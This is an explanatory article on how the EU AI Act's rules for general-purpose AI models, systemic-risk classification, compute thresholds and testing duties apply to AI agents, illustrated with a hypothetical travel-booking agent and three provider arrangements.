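# Do the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and its testing duties, cover AI agents?

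## How the AI Act is built, and what an AI agent is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI on the EU market. The Act sets duties for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model is a large trained network on which developers build many such products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most of the systems.

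This division is hard to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system in which a model takes in information, chooses steps and uses tools to carry out actions such as searching the web, running code, sending email or paying a bill. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, adopted the Act in June 2024, before such products were common, and wrote no separate chapter for them. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the software around it, and the two often come from different companies. It is therefore unclear whether the duties on models, above all the duty to test them, extend to what agents do.

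### A model in a loop

EU law does not define an agent. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help site for companies, there is broad agreement that an agent receives and processes input from its environment and, on that basis, takes actions that may affect the environment. According to the same entry, people use the term loosely, and "agentic AI" sometimes means a more elaborate set-up of several agents working together.

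On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It has no access to a timetable or a bank account, and it retains nothing between calls. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that supplies prompts, memory and tools and calls the model again after each step. Suppose a user in Vienna asks an agent for a Friday train to Venice and a hotel near the station, for at most €250 in total.

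1. The scaffold assembles one long text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (train search, hotel search, payment), stored notes about the user and the request itself. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model returns a function call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings: train search, Vienna to Venice, Friday.
3. Ordinary code in the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.
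4. The next output is a hotel search, and after that a payment. If the train sells out in between, the error message joins the text too, and the model may return a fresh search.
5. The loop stops when the model returns a plain message to the user instead of a call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

Only the scaffold interacts with the railway's website. Without tools, the model could only describe a trip to Venice. The €250 ceiling might be just an instruction in the prompt, which the model might not follow, or it might be a check in the payment code, which the model's output cannot override. These would be two quite different agents with the same model inside.

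Different companies can build the two parts. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from an industry foundation, describes what is probably the most common arrangement, in which a business takes a model from another provider and adds its own instructions, memory and data.

### Two layers of duties

The Act distinguishes between AI systems and general-purpose AI models throughout, starting with its opening provisions. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. "Putting into service" includes supplying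 a system for one's own use, and the Act has no such second trigger for models.

At the system layer, duties depend on what a product is for. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. It classes some other uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Providers of those systems must manage risks, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Transparency rules also require that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI and that generated content carries a mark. Most AI systems fall under none of these special rules, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act.

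The Venice agent would have to tell its user that it is an AI, and probably do little more. If the same model, with much the same scaffold, were used to rank job applicants, the product would be high-risk. This is why *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and claims that an agent's legal treatment depends on who provides and deploys it, its purpose, its field of use and its risk class, not on whether its architecture is agentic. That is sound for the system layer but too broad for the model layer, where the European Commission counts a model's autonomy and tool use among the factors that can decide whether the model carries systemic risk.

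Chapter V of the Act holds the model layer. Under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces in its current wording, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
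- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, the small group whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, that is, arithmetic operations. On top of Article 53, as the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows, the provider must:

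- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

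Neither article mentions agents, scaffolds or the tools a model can call. The first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate "the model", which a provider could read narrowly. The second extends to risks from the model's use, and running a model in an agent is one way of using it.

The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems apply side by side. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats an agent built on another company's model as two regulatory objects: the model, for which the model's provider is responsible under Chapter V, and the agent itself, for which the system's provider is responsible. The European Commission also holds that both sets of rules apply to agents in general, and that the existing definitions of system and model are enough to cover them.

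The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The phrase appears in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of high-risk system that a notified body, an organisation that checks products before sale, is competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But code AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, and nearly every current agent is such a system, so it is unclear which code an agent belongs under. The annex defines no terms and gives the makers of agents no new duty.

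### Which texts bind

Only some of the documents cited on this subject are law. The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without needing a national statute. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively settle disputes about the Act's meaning, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines acknowledges.

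The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain how it interprets the key concepts of Chapter V. They are not binding, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them is relying on the Court to side with it. The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk. The guidelines add a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose. They also add the rule of thumb that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

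The guidelines explain which duties apply to whom, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all model providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. But in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament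 and Council describe the legal effect of such codes as limited and state that they give no presumption of conformity. A provider gets that presumption by following European harmonised standards, to the extent that they cover its duties.

The European Commission's FAQ entry on agents ranks lowest. It is the most direct official answer to the question, but the Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The ranking matters more for agents than for most subjects because the detailed passages on agentic use are in the Code and the FAQ, the two weakest texts.

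### When the duties start

Lawmakers have already changed the timetable once. In July 2026 they postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee those systems were not ready on time. The dates for model providers' duties did not change.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices |
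| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including the transparency rules; Commission enforcement of Chapter V, with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Chapter V, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
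| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

Model providers thus had a year in which the duties applied but the European Commission could not yet fine them. During that year, the Commission promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). In the full press release, the Commission lists AI agents among the tools and services in which companies use these models.

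Because of the postponement, an agent that screens job applicants will not be subject to the high-risk requirements on risk management, testing and human oversight until December 2027. Until then, it is subject to the prohibitions and the transparency rules, but the main safety rules that the Act applies to it are the duties on the underlying model.

### Three cases

The answer depends on who builds the model, who builds the agent and who uses it. Three arrangements illustrate the differences.

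In Case A, a lab sells an agent built on its own model, so it is the provider of both the model and the system. It cannot avoid Chapter V by not selling the model separately, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market when its provider offers a system of its own built on it. For most purposes, the AI Office is the lab's only supervisor. Article 75(1), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, gives the Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and some other sensitive fields.

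In case B, a start-up builds its agent on a model that it rents from a lab. The Venice agent could easily fit this case, with the start-up writing the scaffold, holding the payment credentials and paying the lab for each call to the model. Chapter V binds the lab, which may never see the scaffold. The start-up is responsible for the system and normally answers to a national authority. If a travel agency then uses the product at its own counter, the agency has a third role, that of deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know about one another's work, and those gaps would do the most harm in case B.

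Case C is a lab that runs agents only inside the company, for instance to write code for its next model. There is no customer and no sale, so the first question is whether the model is on the market. The European Commission recognises an exception for purely internal use if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. A leading lab's newest model will often carry systemic risk, so the exception will often not apply to it.

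## Whether an agent is a model, a system or both

Cases A, B and C all split an agent into a model and a system. The European Commission makes the same split and concludes that the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. The argument is mostly sound, but its conclusion is easy to read too broadly.

### Three definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's list of definitions, and the first of them is "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, break it into seven elements:

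1. The system runs on machines.
2. It can operate with some degree of independence from people.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The word "may" makes the third element optional. The fifth most distinguishes AI from other software. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, so a script that pays every invoice under €100 on Fridays is not an AI system, even if its vendor sells it as an agent.

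Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition applies whether the provider sells access over the internet or offers the model as a download. It excludes models that a developer is using only for research, development or prototyping before release. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, point out that the Act never defines "AI model" itself. They take the term to mean a trained mathematical artefact, which is necessary for an AI system but not sufficient. In their example, Opus 4.6 is a model and Claude, the product that people use, is a system.

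The third term, "general-purpose AI system", is easy to confuse with the second. Article 3(66) defines it as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Under Recital 100, this versatility must come from the model inside the system. An office assistant with a browser, an email account and a code interpreter would qualify. If the Venice agent can only search for and buy trips, it probably would not, even though the model inside it could also write poetry or debug code. Under Recital 100, one system can also form part of another, so the rules can in principle accommodate an agent that hands a task to a second agent.

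| | AI system | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Article 3(1) | Article 3(63) | Article 3(66) |
| Can a provider place it on the market? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a provider put it into service? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it have a deployer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| In the Venice example | The whole agent | The language model inside | The whole agent, if it can also serve other purposes |

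Under the AI Act's *Recital 97*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The recital also states that the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply after a model has become part of a system.

### The Commission's argument

The European Commission applies these definitions to agents in the FAQ entry on its help site. Its reasoning has four steps:

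1. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model.
2. It usually has some form of interface, and under recital 97 an interface is a component of a system.
3. An agent is therefore typically an AI system with a general-purpose model inside.
4. The definitions in Article 3(1) and Article 3(63) are thus sufficient to cover agents, and the rules for systems and for models both apply to them.

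The Commission qualifies the first three steps with "typically" or "usually", but not the fourth. It hedges because the term "AI agent" is used loosely. That is fair, but the conclusion should be hedged too. If an agent contains no general-purpose model, the argument implies that only the rules for systems apply to it. The Commission's view is also preliminary, so it could revise any of these steps.

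### Does every agent contain a general-purpose model?

Most current agents use a general-purpose model, because a language model that can plan a trip can usually do many other things. But running a large commercial model at every step is expensive, and Hacker and Holweg cite research in favour of sending simple steps to smaller or specialised models. Some agents could eventually use no large model.

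To decide which models count, the Commission uses a test that a provider can apply with a calculator. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

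Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the line. One with 3 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^22, just below it.

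The Commission favours language in the second condition because it believes that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Text includes computer code. Function calls are also text, so a model that produced only function calls would presumably meet this condition too.

The test is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that only transcribes speech. The other exception covers models below the threshold, which are general-purpose if they can competently do a wide range of tasks. This second exception could matter more as training becomes more efficient, because developers will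 get more general ability from the same compute. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and says it may consider benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in future.

These rules give different answers for different agents:

- A spoken version of the Venice agent might chain three models: one turns the user's speech into text, a large language model plans and calls the tools, and a third reads the answer aloud. Only the second is a general-purpose model. The Commission's examples put narrow transcription and speech-generation models outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP.
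- A warehouse agent might run on one small model, trained with 10^22 FLOP, that turns typed orders into calls to three stock-keeping tools. It falls below the compute line, and its narrowness confirms the result. Nobody owes Chapter V duties for it.
- A program that plays video games observes, chooses and acts, so it fits many descriptions of an agent. The Commission nevertheless treats a model trained only for chess or video games as outside the definition, again even at 10^24 FLOP.
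- A robot's control model that produces only motor commands does not generate language, images or video. It fails the indicative test at any level of compute and could count as general-purpose only by way of the exception for models with broad abilities.

Small language models are hard to classify. The Commission says that it based its test on recital 98, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word). By the rule of thumb above, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. With 5 trillion tokens, still a large amount of data, it reaches only 3 × 10^22. The indicative test would put that model outside Chapter V, while the recital suggests that it should be covered. A start-up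 that trains such a model for its own agent can expect the Commission to start from the compute figure, but the Court of Justice would be free to start from the recital.

*Regulating AI Agents* states the condition more carefully than the FAQ does, saying that the extra duties on models apply when an agent is based on a general-purpose model. The Commission's first premise is therefore true of most agents on sale, but not all.

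### When does a model become a system?

The second premise relies on the interface, which is a weak basis if "interface" means a chat window, because some agents have none. Hacker and Holweg describe an agent that monitors a customer account and sends marketing messages unprompted. But recital 97 mentions a user interface only as an example of the components that turn a model into a system. An agent that works in the background still has further components in the ordinary sense, such as tools, stored data and a loop that calls the model. The premise therefore holds for such agents too, though for a broader reason than the one the Commission gives.

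It is harder to tell where the model ends when a lab sells access to it together with a search tool or a code interpreter that runs on the lab's own servers, as many labs do. The customer receives something between a bare model and a finished agent. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Act leaves open how to treat such additions. They would class retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, as a component of the system even though it sits close to the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the question as a "boundary problem" that needs its own framework. The Commission expressly leaves aside the difference between systems and general-purpose models in its guidelines on AI systems.

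This uncertainty hardly affects whether an agent is a system, since a finished agent has plenty of components on any view. It matters more for testing, because "model" has a broader meaning in the Code's safety chapter than in recital 97.

### Is an action an output?

A model with added components must still meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and one lawmaker has questioned whether agents do. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the legal news service MLex, reported in September 2025 that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, replied that autumn with what she called preliminary observations. She said the Act's risk-based rules apply "to the extent that AI agents are AI systems", as quoted in *Agents and the EU Act* (2026) by the security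 company Netskope.

Lagodinsky objected that this left the main point open. He warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). As Netskope quotes the warning, agents are "specifically designed to perform actions", whereas the definition "appears to focus on systems that produce outputs".

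The Commission has since become firmer that the Act covers agents. In April 2026, Virkkunen said that it does, mainly because they have elements of general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). Two months later, she said that the Act needed no update for agents (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). In July, the Commission issued guidelines on the transparency rules in Article 50 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). Paragraph 31, as quoted by Netskope, says that Article 50(1) covers agents that can interact with people while making bookings, negotiating contracts or buying things. Article 50(1) is a rule for AI systems, so the paragraph makes sense only if such agents are AI systems. Yet the Commission has not answered the objection directly. As Netskope observes of the exchange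 with the lawmaker, the Commission never said whether an action is an output.

The objection has some basis in the text, since the definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions and does not mention actions. But when the Venice agent pays for a hotel, the model contributes only the function call, which is plainly an output. Hacker and Holweg also describe the choice of action as an output of the language model, and the execution that follows as mostly deterministic, meaning that the same call leads to the same result.

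The European Commission's guidelines on AI systems, which predate most of this exchange, also support a broader reading. They explain that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically, and that a system that outputs decisions produces an outcome in its surroundings without human intervention. A hotel payment that no person approves fits that description well. The guidelines also interpret the seventh element to mean that AI systems actively affect their environments, which include data flows and other software.

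Two points in the binding text carry more weight than the guidelines. First, the words "such as" mean that the listed outputs are examples. Second, Article 3(1) does not require everything a system does to be an output, so one qualifying output is enough. An agent that writes a single message to its user has produced content, so it meets this part of the definition however the law classifies its payments.

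Agents readily satisfy the other elements of the definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches the same conclusion, and reads "varying levels of autonomy" to include agents that ask for confirmation before every action. The Commission's guidelines agree in substance, because they treat a system as independent enough if it can generate an output that no person has exactly specified, even when a person supplies the input. The paper also counts an agent's growing memory as adaptiveness. That is debatable, because recital 12 ties adaptiveness to self-learning, but the definition does not require adaptiveness.

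Lagodinsky's question could still matter for rules that depend on outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act applies to some companies outside the EU because people use their systems' output inside it. Suppose a firm in Chicago runs an agent for a local client, and the agent cancels a room booking in Vienna. If the cancellation is an output, its effect in Vienna is a reason to apply the Act. If only the confirmation message counts as output, and the client reads it in Chicago, the case for applying the Act is much weaker. The Commission has not settled this in its answers so far.

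### What it means for the rules to "apply to agents"

Agents, then, are nearly always AI systems, and most of them contain a general-purpose model. The FAQ's conclusion that the rules for both "also apply to AI agents" can mislead because it is ambiguous. It could mean that the whole agent has to meet the duties for models as well as those for systems, or that the system rules apply to the agent and the model rules apply only to the model inside it.

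The second reading is right. Recital 97 keeps the model rules in force for models that form part of a system, but does not extend them to the rest of the system. Some duties in Chapter V would make little sense for a whole agent. For example, the duty to publish a summary of training content could not apply to a scaffold's prompts and payment code, which have no training content. The Commission adopts the same reading later in its FAQ entry. It applies Chapter V to the general-purpose models "typically underlying AI agents" and treats even autonomy and tool use as properties of those models.

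Virkkunen's April 2026 answer needs the same careful reading. A general-purpose AI *system* is a kind of AI system, but Chapter V places duties on providers of general-purpose AI *models*. So even if agents are general-purpose AI systems, Chapter V does not necessarily govern them as such.

In case A, the lab owes both sets of duties, because under recital 97 its model counts as placed on the market together with the agent. The two sets remain separate. The technical documentation under Article 53 concerns the model, while the duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI concerns the agent.

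In case B, the two sets of duties fall on different companies, and the start-up does not become the provider of a model just by adding prompts, memory and tools. If the agent pays for the hotel twice because the start-up's code repeats a payment whenever the first response is slow, the fault is in the scaffold, and the model duties do not cover it. If the agent instead spends €310 because the model did not follow the €250 limit in its prompt, the lab's duty to explain the model's capabilities and limits is relevant, because the start-up needs that information to decide whether it can safely rely on a prompt to enforce a spending limit.

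The start-up could also replace the lab's model with a small one that can only book travel. Chapter V would then no longer apply to any part of the product, and no model provider would have a duty to supply that information. The Venice agent would still be an AI system, and the start-up would still have all the duties it had before.

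## When autonomy and tools make a model one with systemic risk

Chapter V applies to the model inside an agent, but the testing and risk-assessment duties in Article 55 apply only if that model is classified as having systemic risk. Tools and autonomy can move a model into that class, mainly through a Commission decision, but they don't affect the compute figure that the Act uses to presume systemic risk automatically.

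### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level to rise over time and does not tie it to a fixed set of abilities. A model could therefore have high-impact capabilities at release and lack them two years later, only because other models had overtaken it.

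Article 3(65) builds on that term. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on a model.

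If the Venice agent books the wrong hotel, one traveller loses some money, which is not a systemic risk. But suppose the model inside it, given a code interpreter and a network connection, could find and exploit flaws in railway booking software. Few models could do that, the harm would extend well beyond one customer, and anyone with access to the model could attempt the same attack through another product.

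Recital 110 of the Act links systemic risks to agents fairly directly, although it does not use the word "agent". It states that these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and that other factors also affect them, including "the level of autonomy of the model, its access to tools". Its example of what tool use could lead to is the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Though only a recital, it is good evidence that lawmakers had tools in mind when they wrote the definition.

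### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose AI model is classified as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (point (a)), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (point (b)).

Comparing every new model with the best ones would be slow, so Article 51(2) adds a shortcut to point (a), the presumption above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute and is a hundred times the guidelines' indicative line for general-purpose models. The guidelines describe what a provider then has to do:

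1. It estimates the total before the large pre-training run starts, because it has to reserve the computers in advance anyway.
2. If the estimate is above the line, it notifies the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, which can be before training begins. It reports the figure to two significant digits and explains its method.
3. If the estimate is below the line, it keeps counting throughout the model's life and notifies the Commission if the total later crosses the line or is going to.
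4. With the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

In the fourth step, a provider trying to show that its model is not among the most advanced should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises it to add any other information that bears on capabilities, including "expected tool use". The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance of succeeding with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26.

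The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the risk they are meant to contain is still there. A lab presumably could not avoid the classification just by blocking its model's access to the open internet, especially if customers can connect the model to a browser of their own.

Exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so a model below that threshold can still meet point (a). If a lab matched the world's best models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities under the plain words of Article 3(64), and the duties would apply without a Commission decision. But under the guidelines, only crossing 10^25 FLOP or modifying a systemic-risk model enough to pass the one-third test triggers notification. The lab would therefore have the duties of Article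 55 without a clear point at which it had to notify the Commission, and it would have little reason to raise the matter itself.

### What counts as training compute

Under Recital 111, training compute includes the compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

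Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text. It then has an older model write practice problems with solutions, keeps the best tenth for training and publishes none of the problems. This takes 1 × 10^24 FLOP, all of which counts, including the compute used for the discarded nine tenths. Finally, the lab uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as repairing code or booking trips with tools.

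8 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The first two stages together reach only 9 × 10^24, and the practice with tools takes the model over the threshold. Training a model to be a good agent therefore counts toward the total. It would also count if the lab did it six months after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

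The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported compute estimate, so the true total behind a report of 1.1 × 10^25 could be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. A lab that honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 and sent no notification might have used 1.17 × 10^25. Outsiders can rarely check these estimates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

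| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
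| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Running the finished model in an agent | No |

The last row is an inference from Article 51(2), which concerns computation used for training, and from the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111. The Commission's list of exclusions does not mention running a model. There may be an exception if a lab stores private records of its agent's runs and later trains the model on them, because the compute that produced those records looks much like the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

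Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The lab then uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to have the parent write private training examples and 3 × 10^24 to train the small model. The small model's total is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, because the parent's own training does not count. So only the parent falls under the presumption, even if the small model has acquired much of the parent's skill at using tools.

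Scaffolds have a similar effect. Suppose a start-up connects a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a browser, a terminal and a memory, and lets it work on a task for six hours instead of one minute. The resulting agent may finish jobs that the model alone could not. Even if customers used 10^26 FLOP a month running the agent, the compute counted under Article 51(2) would remain 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How well compute tracks ability

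More training compute does make models better on average, which is why lawmakers chose it. But the relationship changes over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4o has 1.77 points and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related ability to compute with a simple formula:

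ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

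The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on three families of Meta's Llama models for the value of *k*, and the results across them range from no yearly saving to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of this calculation, because compute from outside the final training run might distort the relationship. The EU's counting rules leave out much of that outside compute, so for distilled models the official compute count is probably an even worse guide than the paper suggests.

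Reductions in the compute needed for training do not automatically let dangerous models fall below the threshold, because the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve. On the central estimates, better methods add about 0.3 points a year to a model with fixed training compute, while the most advanced models gained 0.55 points a year. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP would therefore have fallen behind the most advanced models by about a quarter of a point a year. On those figures, the presumption would increasingly cover models that were no longer among the most advanced. It would start to miss the most advanced models only if they needed no more than 10^25 FLOP.

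Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 make that possibility less remote. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

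These numbers do not show that the EU's threshold has failed, because McCandlish criticised a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had called that higher figure a starting point when it supported a Californian law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the same figure as in the AI Act. McCandlish expected that change to bring more Claude models under regulation, so some of them must have used more than 10^25. Anthropic has not said whether any of its leading models used less.

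Compute has at least one advantage over pretraining loss, an alternative that the labs are discussing. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. The EU's compute count includes that stage, so it counts some of the training that makes a model useful as an agent, though only as an amount of arithmetic.

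Neither measure reflects what happens after training. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the compute spent while the model runs. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives two sets of forecasts to account for this effect in tests of programming, hacking and AI research. The low forecasts are for agents whose developers have done little to optimise the scaffold, tools and prompts, and the high ones for agents whose developers have done a lot.

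The formula above allows a rough estimate of how much a better scaffold could matter near the threshold. If the scaffold adds 0.1 points of ability, about the distance between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on the same scale, a lab would need e^(0.1/0.168), or about 1.8, times as much compute to get the same gain from training alone. The model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The 0.1 is only an assumption, since Ho and colleagues did not measure the effect of scaffolds separately. But a model already close to the threshold could need only a small improvement to perform like one above it.

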